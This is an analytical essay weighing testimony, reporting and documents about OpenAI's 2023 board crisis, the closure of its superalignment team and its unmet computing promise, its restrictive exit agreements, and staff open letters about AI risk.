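Sutskever also confirmed that he had been waiting for a time when most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". A series of departures from the board in 2023 created that opportunity. Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown* reports that he told the jury he spent about a year gathering evidence. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports only that he had been thinking about his concerns for that long. This fits his deposition better, where he said that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had not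 planned it, because it wasn't feasible.

### Murati on both sides

Murati supplied much of the case against Altman and then led the effort to bring him back. She gave a deposition in 2025, and jurors watched a recording of it on 6 May 2026. By then she was running her own AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, so damage to OpenAI could have helped her.

Murati's most serious claim is that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board's review. Asked in testimony whether he had been telling the truth, she said "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). According to TechYes, she had checked with Kwon after speaking to Altman. AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review* adds that Kwon's account did not match Altman's and that she sent the model for review anyway,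 but it is a weak source for such an important detail.

This is a specific allegation, made under oath by the person Altman was speaking to, that he misreported a safety matter. It appears to describe the same episode as Sutskever's memo, and Sutskever heard about it from her, so the two accounts amount to one witness. Altman could also have misunderstood what Kwon told him. Kwon's account would be stronger evidence than Sutskever's, because Kwon knew what advice he had given.

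Murati described her criticisms of Altman as "completely management related". She said he was not always honest with her, undermined her, and would tell one person one thing and someone else the opposite. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that she still wanted him to remain chief executive.

A document from 30 September 2022 supports her description. In it, Murati listed her complaints about Altman's management, and she apparently gave him the list. This was two months before ChatGPT came out and more than a year before the crisis, so she can't have been preparing for a boardroom vote or a lawsuit. She complained of constant panic and of pressure to do everything quickly. She also wrote that people at OpenAI cited a revenue target of $100 million more often than any other goal, and that to Altman "it didn't matter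 how we got to this number". The document is good evidence about OpenAI's priorities at the time, but it contains little about danger. Murati objected to disorder and to the company paying, in her view, too little attention to what its users wanted.

Murati's conduct during the five days is harder to interpret. Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own, but that Murati was then "strikingly unsupportive" and uninterested in telling her team about the part she had played. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati says she pressed the directors for a fuller justification because OpenAI was about to fall apart. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026) reports that she repeated this at a conference in June 2026, saying the company would probably have collapsed if she hadn't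 acted quickly.

Her private texts partly fit both accounts. Early on the Monday she told Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he couldn't be chief executive. By then, at least, she had heard their case and still wanted him back. She was also texting Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, about the danger of losing researchers "to Demis or Elon".

### Toner and McCauley

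Toner first explained the decision at length in a May 2024 podcast interview, when she was not under oath. That month she and McCauley argued in *The Economist* that nobody could trust an AI company to regulate itself (Fortune, 2024). Both gave depositions in 2025, and jurors heard from them at the 2026 trial. They had lost their board seats and taken much of the blame for the failed dismissal, so proof that Altman was dishonest would vindicate them.

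In the podcast, Toner said that Altman had withheld information from the board and sometimes lied to it. She gave three main examples. The directors learned from social media that OpenAI had released ChatGPT. Altman hadn't told them that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, although he presented himself as having no financial interest in the company. On several occasions, he gave them inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. In her sworn testimony, she described "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause", involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

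Zilis, who was on the board when ChatGPT came out, backed up the first example. She testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about ChatGPT being released without any communication with them. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so she was not a neutral witness in his lawsuit. But Toner, who had no stake in Musk's case, had told the same story two years earlier.

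A March 2025 article by Keach Hagey in *The Wall Street Journal*, which lawyers showed Sutskever at his deposition, contained more specific complaints about safety. In the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that the safety reviewers had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that they had approved only one. Around the same time, months before GPT-4's public release, Microsoft tested it in India without the reviewers' approval. The outside directors learned of the test when an employee mentioned it after a long board meeting.

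Microsoft ran the India test, so the complaint against OpenAI's management is mainly that it did not tell the directors about a missed review. A separate, more serious charge is that the directors were told a model had passed when it hadn't. Neither charge requires anyone to have thought GPT-4 could cause a catastrophe. Lopatto reported that Toner, in her deposition, compared making AI models to alchemy because there was no clear way to test whether they were safe, and described the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. That suggests she saw the reviews as a crude check that OpenAI should still carry out.

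OpenAI's lawyers have suggested that Toner favoured Anthropic. In October 2023 she co-wrote a paper on how governments and companies can show that they mean what they say by making sacrifices. The paper criticised OpenAI's product launches and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and at one point supported removing her from the board. He also testified that on 18 November, the day after Altman's dismissal, she told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He didn't know which company had approached the other.

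By his account, Anthropic co-founders Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are siblings, sounded excited on a call but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. He was "very unhappy" about the proposed merger and remembered Toner as its biggest supporter. According to press reports at the time, Dario Amodei refused to negotiate. OpenAI's lawyer pointed out that Toner had been associated with the funder Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei. These ties make it more plausible that Toner sympathised with Anthropic's approach, but they don't show that she would have gained from a merger.

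Sutskever also recalled the executives telling the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would go against its mission. Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever disagreed, though he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right. Her remark puts the stated purpose of protecting humanity above the company more plainly than anything else insiders report from that week. She made it to a hostile audience when a softer answer might have helped her.

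### Altman's answer

Altman testified on 12 May 2026 as a defendant who risked losing his job, and Ortutay and O'Brien judged that nobody had more to lose from the trial. He has repeatedly said he has no direct stake in OpenAI, and he confirmed in court that he has an indirect one through Y Combinator.

Altman rejected the claims that he was dishonest, calling himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". When Musk's lawyer Molo asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he said "I believe so." Molo then said that people Altman had done business with called him a liar, and Altman replied that he had heard people say that. An honest executive and a dishonest one would probably both answer this way, so his answers give little evidence of whether he was honest. The reports by Ortutay and O'Brien and by Bloomberg include no answer from him about the safety board. A specific denial would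 have been more useful, since lawyers could have compared it with Kwon's recollection and with messages from 2023.

### Was it about danger, honesty or power?

In December 2023 OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about "product safety or security, the pace of development" or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the old board's statement of 17 November had given its reasons accurately. It also found that the directors had the right to dismiss Altman but had acted hastily and without hearing his side, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

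Shear had already said something similar when he took the job in November 2023. He wrote on X that he had checked the board's reasoning, and that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. He added that he would not have accepted the job without the board's support for commercializing OpenAI's models.

Both sources had reasons to prefer this answer. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the investigation, had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, and Shear was trying to calm a staff that was about to walk out. But the directors' actions support this answer. If they had believed that OpenAI's existing models were about to cause a disaster, they would probably not have chosen a successor who intended to keep selling them. Madry, whose job was to evaluate such risks, would also have been unlikely to leave in protest at the dismissal, though he may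 not have known the directors' reasons, and he was leaving alongside close colleagues.

The specific complaints about safety contradict WilmerHale less directly than they seem to. "Safety" can mean how dangerous a model is, or whether a company follows its safety procedures and reports on them truthfully. Murati's story about Kwon, the unapproved additions to GPT-4 and the India test all concern procedures. It would be reasonable for a lawyer to describe each of them as a loss of trust and for a director to call them safety concerns.

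The directors' reasoning did involve danger in a more general way. Murati texted Altman that they "don't care if everyone quits" and didn't want his "hand on agi". She was relaying other people's views in the middle of a crisis, but she had no obvious reason to invent this one, and it wasn't what Altman wanted to hear. Republic World reports that Sutskever told the jury Altman's conduct was "not conducive to safe AGI". On this view, his honesty mattered so much because of what OpenAI was trying to build. A habit of telling people what they want to hear is much worse in someone who may end up in charge of the most powerful technology in the world than in the head of most companies, where it is a nuisance.

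This resembles the fear about who would control AGI that Sutskever and Brockman expressed to Musk in 2017. By 2025 Sutskever sounded resigned. He thought whoever ended up in charge of AGI would very probably be skilled at power, and compared the choice to "choosing between different politicians". Nothing in his remarks or the text messages suggests that anyone thought OpenAI's models in 2023 already threatened humanity.

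Some of the evidence also fits an ordinary struggle for power. Sutskever waited until he had the votes to remove Altman. According to press reports, Altman had reduced Sutskever's role that October, and the memo complained, among other things, that Altman had told Sutskever and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Toner had her own board seat to defend. But D'Angelo and McCauley gained neither jobs nor shares from the dismissal. Directors who distrust a chief executive also need votes to remove him, so Sutskever's wait is not evidence against the board's stated reasons.

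The directors appear to have stopped believing Altman and to have thought that a board meant to protect humanity could not work with a chief executive it didn't believe. This reading explains most of the testimony. Personal rivalry probably also helped bring the matter to a vote.

### The letter threatening to leave

By the usual count, 745 of about 770 employees signed the letter of 20 November. They demanded that the board resign and threatened to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft if it did not. In the text that Field quotes, they complained that the way the board removed the two men had "undermined our mission and company". Some people took the letter to mean that OpenAI's staff rejected the directors' worries about AI, which is a different complaint.

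The signers also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and *The Information* reported that Altman's removal had put the deal at risk. Many employees stood to lose a large sum if the company collapsed. An employee who was afraid of AI would also want to sell her shares, so this financial motive doesn't show that the signers thought AI was safe.

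Employees were also under pressure to sign. Executives signed, hundreds of employees posted hearts and the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people", and anyone who refused stood apart from nearly all their colleagues. Toner later said that many staff had feared retaliation if they didn't support Altman. As the number of signatures grew, signing also became more sensible for people who had no opinion about him, since the alternative was to stay behind after most of their colleagues left. Later signatures are therefore weaker evidence of belief than the first few.

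A signature is weak evidence about the signer when almost everyone signs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the letter would have been signed by 98% of the employees who were relaxed about AI and 90% of those who were badly frightened by it. A reader who thought there was a 50% chance that a particular employee was frightened should lower that estimate to about 48% after seeing her name on the letter. If she had refused to sign, the reader should raise it to about 83%. But only about 25 people did not sign, and some of them may have been away.

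The letter wasn't entirely spontaneous either. Altman and Murati exchanged 78 texts between Sunday evening and Monday morning, and in them he asked whether it was time to send the letter to the board. She thought it wouldn't matter. Her name was first on the list of signatories, and she later told a Microsoft executive that Sutskever had signed "our petition".

Murati's and Sutskever's signatures are the most informative because we know what they thought of Altman. Murati had given Sutskever the screenshots, and he had recommended dismissing Altman based on them. Neither has withdrawn the criticisms. Sutskever said that he signed to save the company from destruction, and Fortune (2023) reported at the time that he regretted his part in the removal. He hadn't expected the employees to feel strongly either way. So someone could sign while thinking that Altman was a habitual liar, and presumably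 also while thinking that AI might kill everyone.

The letter is some evidence of the staff's priorities. OpenAI had a nonprofit board so that people without shares could overrule those who had them. Nearly all the staff said they would rather build the same technology inside Microsoft, which had no such board, than stay under directors who had used that power. Their threat is weaker evidence than an actual move would have been, because they may have expected not to carry it out, but it was enough to force out three of the four directors. Some signers may have reasoned that if OpenAI broke up, its researchers would end up at less careful companies, much as Altman had argued in 2015 that someone other than Google should build AGI first.

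### How the leadership treated safety reviews

If Murati's account is accurate, Altman misdescribed legal advice at least once in a way that would have let a model skip its safety review. This would be evidence that he gave the review a low priority, but much weaker evidence about how dangerous he thought AI was. He might have feared AGI and considered an updated GPT-4 harmless, or he might have thought all the talk of catastrophe was nonsense. In the testimony released so far, Sutskever, Murati and Toner accuse him of many things, but not of privately dismissing the dangers he described in public. The crisis therefore provides little evidence about whether OpenAI's warnings about AI were sincere.

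Toner's account should make outsiders more cautious about OpenAI's public statements about its own safeguards. She was a director with a legal right to information about the company, and she says she could not rely on what its chief executive told her about its safety processes. Customers and regulators would usually be less able than she was to find out whether such statements were accurate.

Sutskever, Murati and Toner all say under oath that Altman was sometimes dishonest. WilmerHale confirmed that the directors had lost trust in him but did not publicly rule on whether they were right to. The witnesses' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their conclusions separately, because Sutskever relied on Murati and the board relied partly on both. The accounts differ on how well the board handled the dismissal. The statement of 17 November refers to a "deliberative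 review process", but WilmerHale found that there had been no full inquiry, and Sutskever called the process rushed, which he attributed to the directors' inexperience.

Several documents could settle more of this. OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) noted that OpenAI published only a summary of WilmerHale's findings. It also said that the lawyers had submitted a report, but Altman later recalled that the new directors received oral briefings, and someone else who was involved disputed his account. At Sutskever's deposition, the lawyers agreed to return their copies of the 52-page memo, and Musk's side complained that it had never received the memo about Brockman. The court released only parts of the depositions it unsealed in January 2026, and TechYes's list of witnesses doesn't include D'Angelo. He probably asked for the 52-page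 memo, and he is the only director who voted to remove Altman and then stayed on the board.

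## Resignations from OpenAI's safety teams and the contracts that kept leavers quiet

Six months after Altman's return, OpenAI lost both leaders of its superalignment team, its main project on controlling very advanced AI. Sutskever, who had not worked there since the crisis, announced his departure on 14 May 2024, and Jan Leike resigned within hours. OpenAI had formed the team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI more intelligent than all humans combined. After the two resignations, it told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was closing the team and moving them to other work, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024).

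Other safety staff left before and after them. William Saunders, a superalignment researcher, had resigned in February, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance, had left in April. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of the staff working on AGI safety had gone by August. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on how ready it and the world were for AGI, left in October. Rosie Campbell, from his AGI Readiness team, left soon afterwards.

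### What the leavers complained about

Most of the complaints were about OpenAI's leaders. Kokotajlo said he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". Saunders said on a podcast in July 2024 that he used to ask himself whether OpenAI was more like the Apollo programme or the Titanic, and that he did not want to work for the "Titanic of AI". In a post on X quoted by OODA Loop, Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's "core priorities" until "we finally reached a breaking point". He also wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

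Leike complained about resources, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute" (computing power). Brundage gave milder reasons in his farewell post, saying that he wanted to be more independent and that OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had "become too much". Campbell wrote that she was "unsettled by some of the shifts" of the past year and thought she could do more from outside. Sutskever made no complaint. He said only that he was going to work on a "very personally meaningful" project, which turned out to be Safe Superintelligence.

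The six thought the technology was dangerous, but none of them said that a model in OpenAI's labs had frightened them into leaving. Leike called building machines smarter than people "inherently dangerous", and Kokotajlo told *The New York Times* in June 2024 that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. These fears were the background to their complaints. The resignations are good evidence of what the leavers themselves believed, because someone who thought AGI was a fantasy would hardly resign because the wrong people were going to build it.

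Leike's posts are much weaker evidence of what the executives believed, because he would have had the same disagreement with executives who feared AI as with executives who thought the subject was silly. In the last of the posts, which Goldman (2024) quotes, he also suggested that the company could improve, telling staff to "feel the AGI" and saying he was counting on them to change the culture.

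Brundage came closest to describing the executives' private views. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leadership would find this controversial. He added that whether they were on course to be ready in time was a different question. Brundage was leaving on good terms and OpenAI had offered to support his new work, so he had little reason to falsely attribute an embarrassing opinion to his bosses. His statement is still one person's impression of what several others thought.

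Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who spent two years working on safety at OpenAI, gave a similar impression of its ordinary staff. In *Openness on OpenAI*, he wrote that the people he met there were "dead serious" about getting AI right. Outsiders sometimes imagine instead that the staff laugh at anyone who takes the talk of safety seriously. Aaronson admitted that he had mostly met those who cared about safety, and he thought it fair to ask whether good intentions could survive bad incentives.

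The superalignment team's closure may also have a more ordinary explanation. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes how technology companies often set up a team of idealists to prevent harm and support it for a while, until executives lose interest and cut its budget. Some of the idealists speak out, and the company dissolves the team and announces that its work is now everybody's responsibility. Platformer's earlier examples are Frances Haugen's disclosures at Meta and Google's dismissal of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru. Neither case required executives to believe anything about human extinction. So the closure of a safety team is, by itself, little evidence of whether a company fears AI or only says it does.

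### The promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing power

Outsiders can check Leike's complaint about computing power more easily than whether Kokotajlo was right to lose trust in his managers, because OpenAI had named a figure. When it announced the superalignment team, OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It also warned that superintelligent AI could threaten humanity's existence and admitted, "We don't have a solution for steering and controlling a potentially superintelligent AI".

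Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never got anything close to this. OpenAI reviewed its computing budget every quarter, and the team's regular share was far below what its members expected. Researchers could also ask for extra chips between reviews, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. The same people said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and that Murati was among those involved in the decisions. Neither responded to Kahn. In April 2026, according to Tech Brew, *The New Yorker* put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

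The comparison between 1% and 20% exaggerates the shortfall, however. The promise covered four years, and OpenAI closed the team after ten months. Spread evenly, 20% over 48 months comes to

$$20\%\times\frac{10}{48}\approx 4.2\%$$

of the July 2023 total by the time the team closed. If *The New Yorker*'s percentages refer to that total, the team got between a quarter and a half of what it was due. And nobody had said that OpenAI would spread the computing evenly. One of Kahn's sources complained that the promise could have meant 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk of it in the fourth. On that reading OpenAI was not yet behind in May 2024, although by closing the team it made sure that the team would never receive the rest.

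OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's questions. Altman and Brockman replied to Leike on X, thanking him and saying the company had to "keep elevating our safety work". They wanted closer testing of the models OpenAI was developing and less theorising about how to make future ones safe. In August 2024 Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing power to safety efforts "across the entire company", as it had said the previous July.

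OpenAI had originally promised the computing power for research on controlling superintelligence. The later version would presumably also cover training ChatGPT to refuse a request for a bomb recipe. Such work may well deserve the computing power, but OpenAI could keep the broader promise without doing any research on controlling superintelligence. Outsiders also can't check the broader promise unless they know what OpenAI counts as safety.

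Refusals of this kind are better evidence of priorities than warnings are. An executive can warn about superintelligence without taking any resources away from products. But a chip that is running a safety experiment can't also train the next model or serve customers, so managers have to rank these uses when they decide who gets it. OpenAI had also chosen the 20% figure itself, so it couldn't complain that its critics had set an unreasonable standard.

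Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company that puts controlling superintelligence first has a 90% chance of publicly warning about it in a given year, and one that puts products first has a 75% chance. A warning is then only 1.2 times as likely from the first kind of company as from the second. Suppose also that managers have a 10% chance of routinely refusing the control team's requests for chips at the first kind of company and a 60% chance at the second. Refusals are then six times as likely at the second kind, so they are stronger evidence of a company's priorities than a warning is.

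It is less clear what the refusals show about the executives' beliefs. They may have thought that superintelligence was dangerous but many years away, that Leike's research was unlikely to work, or that falling behind Google would be worse for everyone. But OpenAI had told the public that the problem was urgent and that this team was how it meant to solve it. An executive who believed both statements would have been reluctant to turn down the team's requests quarter after quarter. The broken promise is therefore some evidence that in July 2023 OpenAI overstated its concern, or at least how much it intended to do about it. On this point Leike's complaint supports the sceptics, although people who are worried about AI cite it more often.

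Five of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of computing power got worse after the board crisis, when the team lost Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. If they are right, office politics was partly responsible, since Sutskever had just tried to remove the chief executive. The remaining source said the team had been short of computing power from the start. If that is right, OpenAI was failing to keep its promise soon after announcing it, and the crisis can't be the explanation. The reports don't settle which account is correct, and both could be partly true.

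### How the exit agreements worked

Kahn's sources would not give their names because they were afraid of losing their jobs, their vested shares or both. The fear of losing shares came from OpenAI's contracts.

OpenAI employees received much of their pay as equity that vested over time. At most companies, employees keep vested shares whatever happens later, but OpenAI's documents made even vested equity depend on signing a release after leaving. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, revealed that the release came with a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI, and that even acknowledging the agreement would violate it. Leavers who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, which for many was worth millions of dollars.

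Leavers generally had 60 days to sign, but Vox, which published Piper's reporting, found two cases in which the papers OpenAI sent expired after seven. That left a week to find a lawyer to read a long and complicated contract. The documents also contained a second threat, which was that OpenAI could bar former employees from the share sales it organised. Because the shares did not trade on a stock exchange, these sales were usually the only way to turn them into cash, so a leaver could keep her shares but be unable to sell them.

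Kokotajlo refused to sign. He told *The New York Times* that the equity at risk was worth about $1.7 million and made up most of what he owned. He had no assurance at the time that he would keep any of it.

Piper's article appeared on 17 May 2024, the same day as Leike's posts. Altman responded the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that he "did not know this was happening and I should have", and that the company was already correcting its paperwork. Four days later Vox published leaked documents that made it harder to believe he hadn't known. One, dated 10 April 2023, set up the holding company for OpenAI's equity and gave the company wide powers over former employees' shares. Business Insider noted that Altman had signed it. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious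 and unusual".

The documents show that Altman had the opportunity to know about the terms, though Gizmodo took them to suggest that he did know. Chief executives sign many long legal documents, and many rely on their lawyers to explain the contents, so his signature is only moderate evidence against his denial. Kwon, whose job made him much more likely to have read such terms, apologised for the distress they had caused. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise not to criticise it and said it would not cancel their equity. Kokotajlo was therefore no longer in danger of losing his shares, though he had decided to give them up when the threat still looked real. That July, whistleblowers complained to the US securities regulator about OpenAI's agreements.

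The agreements don't show that OpenAI was hiding a particular danger. A company might want such a clause because its models were frightening, because its managers were unpleasant, or because its lawyers copied severe terms from elsewhere and nobody objected. But the agreements fit badly with the idea that OpenAI encouraged its researchers to talk about catastrophe as advertising. If such talk helped sales, a safety researcher who left and told newspapers that the product might kill everyone would have helped the company, yet OpenAI's contract would have penalized her for it. This objection isn't decisive, since a company may like warnings from its chief executive but dislike the same warnings from a former employee who adds that the executive can't be trusted.

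### Why silence meant little and refusal meant a lot

Before May 2024, people who wanted to know why OpenAI's safety staff were leaving had very little evidence, and they disagreed about whether the silence meant that nothing was wrong or that something terrible was. Platformer's *OpenAI loses its voice* asked why Sutskever had said so little about his departure, and pointed to the non-disclosure terms that Piper had just revealed. Sutskever had a very large stake in OpenAI, and in 2017 he had kept quiet about his doubts for fear of losing a partner. His bland statement was consistent with almost anything he might have felt, including real contentment.

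The likelihood ratio shows how little anyone could have learned from a leaver's silence while the clause was in force. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30% of the people leaving a safety team have serious concerns about the company's handling of danger. While the clause is in force, 5% of those with concerns refuse to sign, and the rest sign and say nothing. Among those without concerns, 0.2% refuse. Once the company lifts the clause, half of those with concerns criticise it in public, as do 3% of the others, because of unrelated grievances.

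| What the leaver does | Chance if she has concerns | Chance if she has none | Likelihood ratio | Chance that she has concerns, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing while the clause is in force | 95% | 99.8% | 0.95 | 29% |
| Refuses to sign | 5% | 0.2% | 25 | 91% |
| Says nothing after the clause is gone | 50% | 97% | 0.52 | 18% |

While the clause is in force, a leaver's silence changes the estimate by only one percentage point, because nearly everybody is silent whatever they think. After the company lifts it, silence becomes evidence that the leaver was content, but only mild evidence, because former employees still have friends at the company, may need references, and may be waiting to sell their shares.

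The figure for refusal depends heavily on the 0.2%, which is a guess about something rare. A few people would turn down any gagging clause on principle, even if they had nothing to say. If 1% of contented leavers did so, the ratio would fall to 5 and the figure in the last column would be 68%. Still, a leaver who refuses to sign gains only the freedom to criticise OpenAI, and somebody who doesn't expect to use that freedom has almost no reason to give up $1.7 million for it.

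Kokotajlo may have valued the equity at less than its full amount. If he thought there was a 70% chance that AI would make money worthless before he could spend it, the equity was worth only about $510,000 to him in expectation. That discount is probably too large, because his 70% covered outcomes short of extinction and had no such deadline. Discounting the equity hardly weakens the evidence. Whether he gave up the full value of the shares in order to speak or valued them less because he expected a catastrophe, he acted like someone who believed what he was saying. His refusal can't show whether he was right about OpenAI's leaders.

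Leike also took a risk, though its size isn't known. He published his criticisms the day before Altman promised that nobody would lose vested equity. Either he had not signed the agreement or he was ready to break it. Later that month he joined Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

### Campbell's testimony

On 7 May 2026 Campbell, a former safety employee at OpenAI, testified for Musk in his lawsuit. She told the jury that while she worked there, from 2021 to 2024, the company had become less interested in research and more interested in products.

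When Campbell joined OpenAI, she said, it had two teams working on long-term safety. One, which became superalignment, was meant to keep AI under human control and in line with human values. Campbell's team prepared for the arrival of superhuman AI and, according to Local News Matters, worried particularly about a few companies gaining control of most of the world's AI. OpenAI closed both teams in 2024. It offered the members of her team other jobs, but about half left the company, according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*. Campbell could not find a role doing the work she cared about. She told the jury that OpenAI would struggle to fulfil its mission without such work, according to Local News Matters.

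Campbell also explained why she was one of the roughly 745 people who signed the November 2023 letter demanding Altman's return. She was afraid that without him OpenAI's staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She gave this explanation two and a half years later, as a witness against Altman, and may have remembered her motives as more high-minded than they were. But her explanation fits what other people were saying that week, and it is another reason not to read the letter as a vote of confidence in him. She also said that after his return she was concerned that the new directors did not have the same kind of experience with safety as those they replaced.

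OpenAI's lawyers asked her in cross-examination whether she understood that developing AI took enormous computing power, the kind the Microsoft deals supplied. She agreed that commercial products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". This part of her evidence is weak, or at least very contestable. OpenAI's founders had concluded in 2017 that they couldn't build AGI without far more money for computing, and Leike complained that his safety research had too little computing power.

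Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court* noted that she also conceded that xAI, Musk's own company, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. This concession makes the rest of her account more believable because it embarrassed the side that had called her. A witness who was simply trying to help Musk or hurt OpenAI would have been more likely to say that she didn't know enough about xAI to compare them. The concession also limits what follows from her account, because OpenAI may have neglected long-term safety and still have taken more care than some of its competitors. In that case, its executives could tell themselves that the world was better off with OpenAI in the lead.

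Five days later Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who had joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, gave the jury a very different account. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports his testimony that he had not known OpenAI to put profit ahead of safety, and that about 200 people there worked on safety. As a director he had an interest in defending the company, and he arrived after the superalignment team had closed. But his testimony and Campbell's don't really conflict, because the work he described included training models to answer properly and monitoring how people use them after release, while Campbell was talking about preparations for systems that did not exist yet. A company can employ 200 people to work on the safety of its current models and still close both teams that were preparing for future ones, which is roughly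 the change Altman and Brockman had announced in their reply to Leike.

Altman later told *The New Yorker*, in remarks quoted by Tech Brew, that his "vibes don't match" much of the traditional thinking about AI safety, though OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". If he already felt that way in July 2023, the superalignment announcement may never have expressed his view of the danger. It appeared under the names of Sutskever and Leike, who probably meant it, but they did not decide how many chips their team would get.

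## Open letters, complaints and court briefs signed by staff

On 4 June 2024, less than three weeks after Piper revealed OpenAI's exit agreements, Kokotajlo and twelve other people published a joint letter asking AI companies to let their staff speak. Staff have since signed joint statements in much larger numbers, including one in July 2026 with more than 1,200 names. A single grievance can't explain so many signatures, as it might explain one resignation, but all the signers have to accept the same words, and they usually want to persuade somebody, such as a governor or a judge. They tend to write about facts that outsiders can check and about what they want done. They seldom report what their colleagues or bosses believe about the danger, which would be the most direct evidence of whether the companies mean their warnings.

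### Two complaints about silence

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* had thirteen signers in June 2024, eleven of them current or former OpenAI employees. Seven people signed by name and six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only named signer then working at an AI company.

The signers asked companies to make four commitments:

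- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay;
- to provide a verifiably anonymous way of taking concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation;
- to let staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

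The signers accepted that staff should try an adequate anonymous channel first, once one existed.

Some of the letter's factual claims were easy to check. For example, the signers wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and Vox had published OpenAI's documents two weeks earlier. They also wrote that companies held substantial private information about what their systems could do and how adequate their safeguards were. This is very likely true, but the signers didn't say the information was alarming.

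The signers listed risks ranging from deeper inequality to a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". Kokotajlo, who put the chance of catastrophe at 70%, could sign that, but so could someone who put it at 1%. The signers also wrote that AI companies had acknowledged these risks. Those acknowledgments were already public, so this doesn't show what the companies' executives thought in private.

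In the same month, one or more whistleblowers complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator that protects investors. They argued that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting problems to the authorities. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* was based on a follow-up letter of 1 July, which the newspaper got from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. The whistleblowers' lawyer said the SEC had responded, but the Post couldn't establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. On 1 August Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that the agreements might be "stifling your employees from making protected disclosures".

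ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that the phrase "one or more" comes from the whistleblowers' letter, so outsiders can't tell how many people complained. The number hardly matters here, because the accusation was about the wording of contracts, and anybody holding a contract can read it. For the same reason, it matters little that the complainants had a possible financial motive, since US law lets the SEC pay whistleblowers a share of large penalties. If an anonymous person had instead reported that Altman privately laughed at the idea of catastrophe, readers would have needed to know who she was, how she knew and what she stood to gain.

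*Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, presented OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements as a barrier to reporting concerns about AI safety. They may well have been one, but both the agreements and the complaint are evidence about how OpenAI treated criticism and very little else.

### Signing against an employer or an investment

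In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. The bill also included protections for whistleblowers. OpenAI opposed it, saying it would slow innovation. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reports that about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta publicly supported it.

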